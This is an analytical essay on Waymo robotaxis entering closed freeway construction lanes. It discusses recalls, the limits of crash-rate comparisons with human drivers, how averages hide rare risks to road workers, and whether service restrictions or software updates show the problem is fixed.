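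Waymo has publicly described its system only in general terms. A large learned model interprets the sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car, which further checks then verify. A car could enter a closed lane because of the learned model, the checks, an out-of-date map or the way operations staff handled a planned closure. The filings therefore record failures of the whole service and are only indirect evidence about the learned policy. In Fail2Drive's simulated construction zones, by contrast, researchers could remove the cones and see what changed.

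The filings also do not show that the closures were unseen in training. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways and that the service was not ready for them. This is a fair objection to calling them edge cases, but some construction zones can still have uncommon layouts, and the cars entered them in different ways in April and May.

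### Incidents without crashes

Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 autumn entries, so a measure based only on crashes would count each as perfect driving. A benchmark that gives zero for leaving the drivable area would penalize them only if somebody had marked the closed lanes as undrivable. NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive driver, wouldn't help much either, because an empty closed lane may not present a conflict to respond to.

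Eleven entries without a collision are also weak evidence that entering is safe. If each entry had a 10% chance of a collision, 11 in a row would still be collision-free almost a third of the time (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31). With a 24% chance, this would happen about 5% of the time. These figures assume the entries were independent. Several cars entering the same work area on the same night would provide less evidence than the same number entering at different sites.

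The entries seem to come in groups. Twelve of the 13 in spring happened on two days, and three cars entered the closure on 5 November. Human drivers' habits vary, so most will handle a confusing set of cones correctly even if a few don't. But robotaxis run much the same software, so a layout that misleads one car may mislead every robotaxi that follows. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with seven cars entering closed lanes in one day.

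Incident counts alone can't show whether the June update helped, because the comparison also depends on how far the cars drove on freeways. The 13 spring entries fall within 38 days and the 11 autumn entries within 40, so the daily rates are similar. Suppose the cars drove 2 million freeway miles in the first period. If they drove 5 million in the second, the rate fell from 6.5 to 2.2 entries per million miles. If they drove only 1 million, it rose to 11.

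Even freeway miles are a rough denominator, since a car that drives only by day may pass few closures. A better measure would be entries per thousand closures encountered, with separate figures for ramps, cones and moving police cars. It would also help to know how fast and how far each car drove inside the closure, and how close it came to workers. A human benchmark would need the same data for ordinary drivers, who also enter closed lanes but rarely report it if nothing happens.

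### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo defends its cars by citing crash rates. In June, TNW reported the company's claim that its cars had 13 times fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers, over more than 170 million miles. By November, according to Potter, Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

Thirteen times fewer crashes is about 7.7% of the human rate, and 95% fewer is 5%. If both figures use the same definitions, the crash rate relative to human drivers fell by about a third between them. A change in the cities or roads covered could have caused some of that drop.

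An independent analysis of federal data by the Los Angeles Times, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The newspaper also reported that the total number of accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road.

Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026 up to 19 November, or 94%. Waymo also has by far the largest fleet, so this share doesn't show that its cars crash more often per mile. If Waymo drove 97% of the autonomous miles, for example, its crash rate would be less than half that of the other companies combined. The count also includes crashes that other drivers caused. The city totals of 267 in San Francisco and 195 in Los Angeles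 don't show which city is more dangerous for the cars, because the miles driven in each aren't given.

There are good reasons to be careful with the comparison to people as well:

- **Roads:** Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. A robotaxi fleet that adds freeway miles can therefore lower its crash rate without driving any better, unless the human benchmark includes the same share of freeway driving.
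- **Reporting:** People leave many minor crashes unreported, whereas robotaxi companies have to report theirs. This makes an uncorrected comparison unfair to Waymo.
- **Rare outcomes:** US drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, people would have about two deaths in 170 million miles, which is too few for a reliable comparison of fatal crashes.
- **Software versions:** The total covers years of driving with software that has since changed. Miles from before the freeway service began say almost nothing about freeway closures.

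These objections don't cancel a reduction as large as 82% or 95%, but the last one is the most relevant here. Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its areas, for about a year with interruptions. A total that comes mostly from city streets gives little information about how its cars handle a coned-off freeway lane.

### How both can be true

An average crash rate weights each situation by how much driving takes place in it. Here are invented figures for human drivers and a robotaxi fleet:

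| | Share of miles | Human crashes per million miles | Robotaxi crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 99.9% | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Near closed lanes | 0.1% | 10 | 100 |
| **All driving** | **100%** | **4.0** | **0.9** |

Waymo's robotaxis crash ten times as often as human drivers near closed freeway lanes, but have 78% fewer crashes overall. Fixing the problem completely would lower their average crash rate only from 0.9 to 0.8, so someone who looked only at the average might not notice the problem or its fix.

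The average is still the right figure for some purposes. With these numbers, a passenger on a random trip is much safer in the robotaxi. But the extra risk often falls on people who aren't passengers. A road worker who spends a whole shift beside a closed lane gains little from safer driving elsewhere. The DMV's order was about the risk to workers, vehicles and equipment in the construction zones.

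Two outside experts also distinguish the general safety record from the freeway problem. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco says autonomous vehicles remain safer than human drivers but often can't understand context. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University calls the incidents concerning and welcomes the firmer regulation.

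### Restricting where the cars drive

Waymo had no finished software fix when it filed the November recall for closed lanes. Its interim remedy was to stop driverless freeway trips. This immediately lowers the chance that a car will enter a closed freeway lane to almost zero, but the driving policy may be as likely as before to make the mistake.

The restriction removes the row for closed lanes from the table above. This improves the fleet's average to 0.8 but provides no new evidence of how the fleet would drive in those lanes. A policy that generalises would maintain its performance when closed lanes were included again, including at closures with layouts its developers had never tested.

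A restriction also works only if the company can predict where the problem will occur. Freeways are easy to exclude because they are on the map. Planned construction is harder to exclude because the listed times and places can be wrong, and a traffic break to clear debris may begin without notice. Waymo first tried a narrower limit, adjusting where its cars could drive on 6 November to keep them away from closed lanes, but three more cars entered a work area on 9 November. It added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

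Waymo had used the same kind of remedy for flooded roads. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April while it worked on a permanent fix, according to a letter from NHTSA. It still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

Avoiding freeways also has drawbacks. Koopman points out that freeways matter most for airport trips, which are a large part of the potential business. The cars also have to make some of these trips on surface streets, where they may meet officers directing traffic. Waymo couldn't easily exclude every intersection where that might happen, so it needed a software fix for hand signals, which it had finished installing by 6 November.

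A software update may also be narrow, fixing the recorded incidents but not the next variation, much as a policy can learn its training scenes without handling new ones. Waymo improved its recognition of construction zones in June, but in October its cars were again entering closed lanes. Something similar may have happened with school buses. The Straits Times, in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, reports that most of the school bus violations under investigation came after the company said it had installed a fix. NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether that fix worked.

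Waymo could get better evidence from its continuing tests with specialists behind the wheel. It could freeze a software version, drive it past closures that played no part in its development, and count how often the specialist had to take over to keep the car out of the closed lanes. If there were no failures at 300 independent closures, the true failure rate would probably be below 1%. That might still be too high for a fleet that passes thousands of closures, and success at 300 similar rows of cones would be weak evidence that the car could handle a police car weaving across the lanes.
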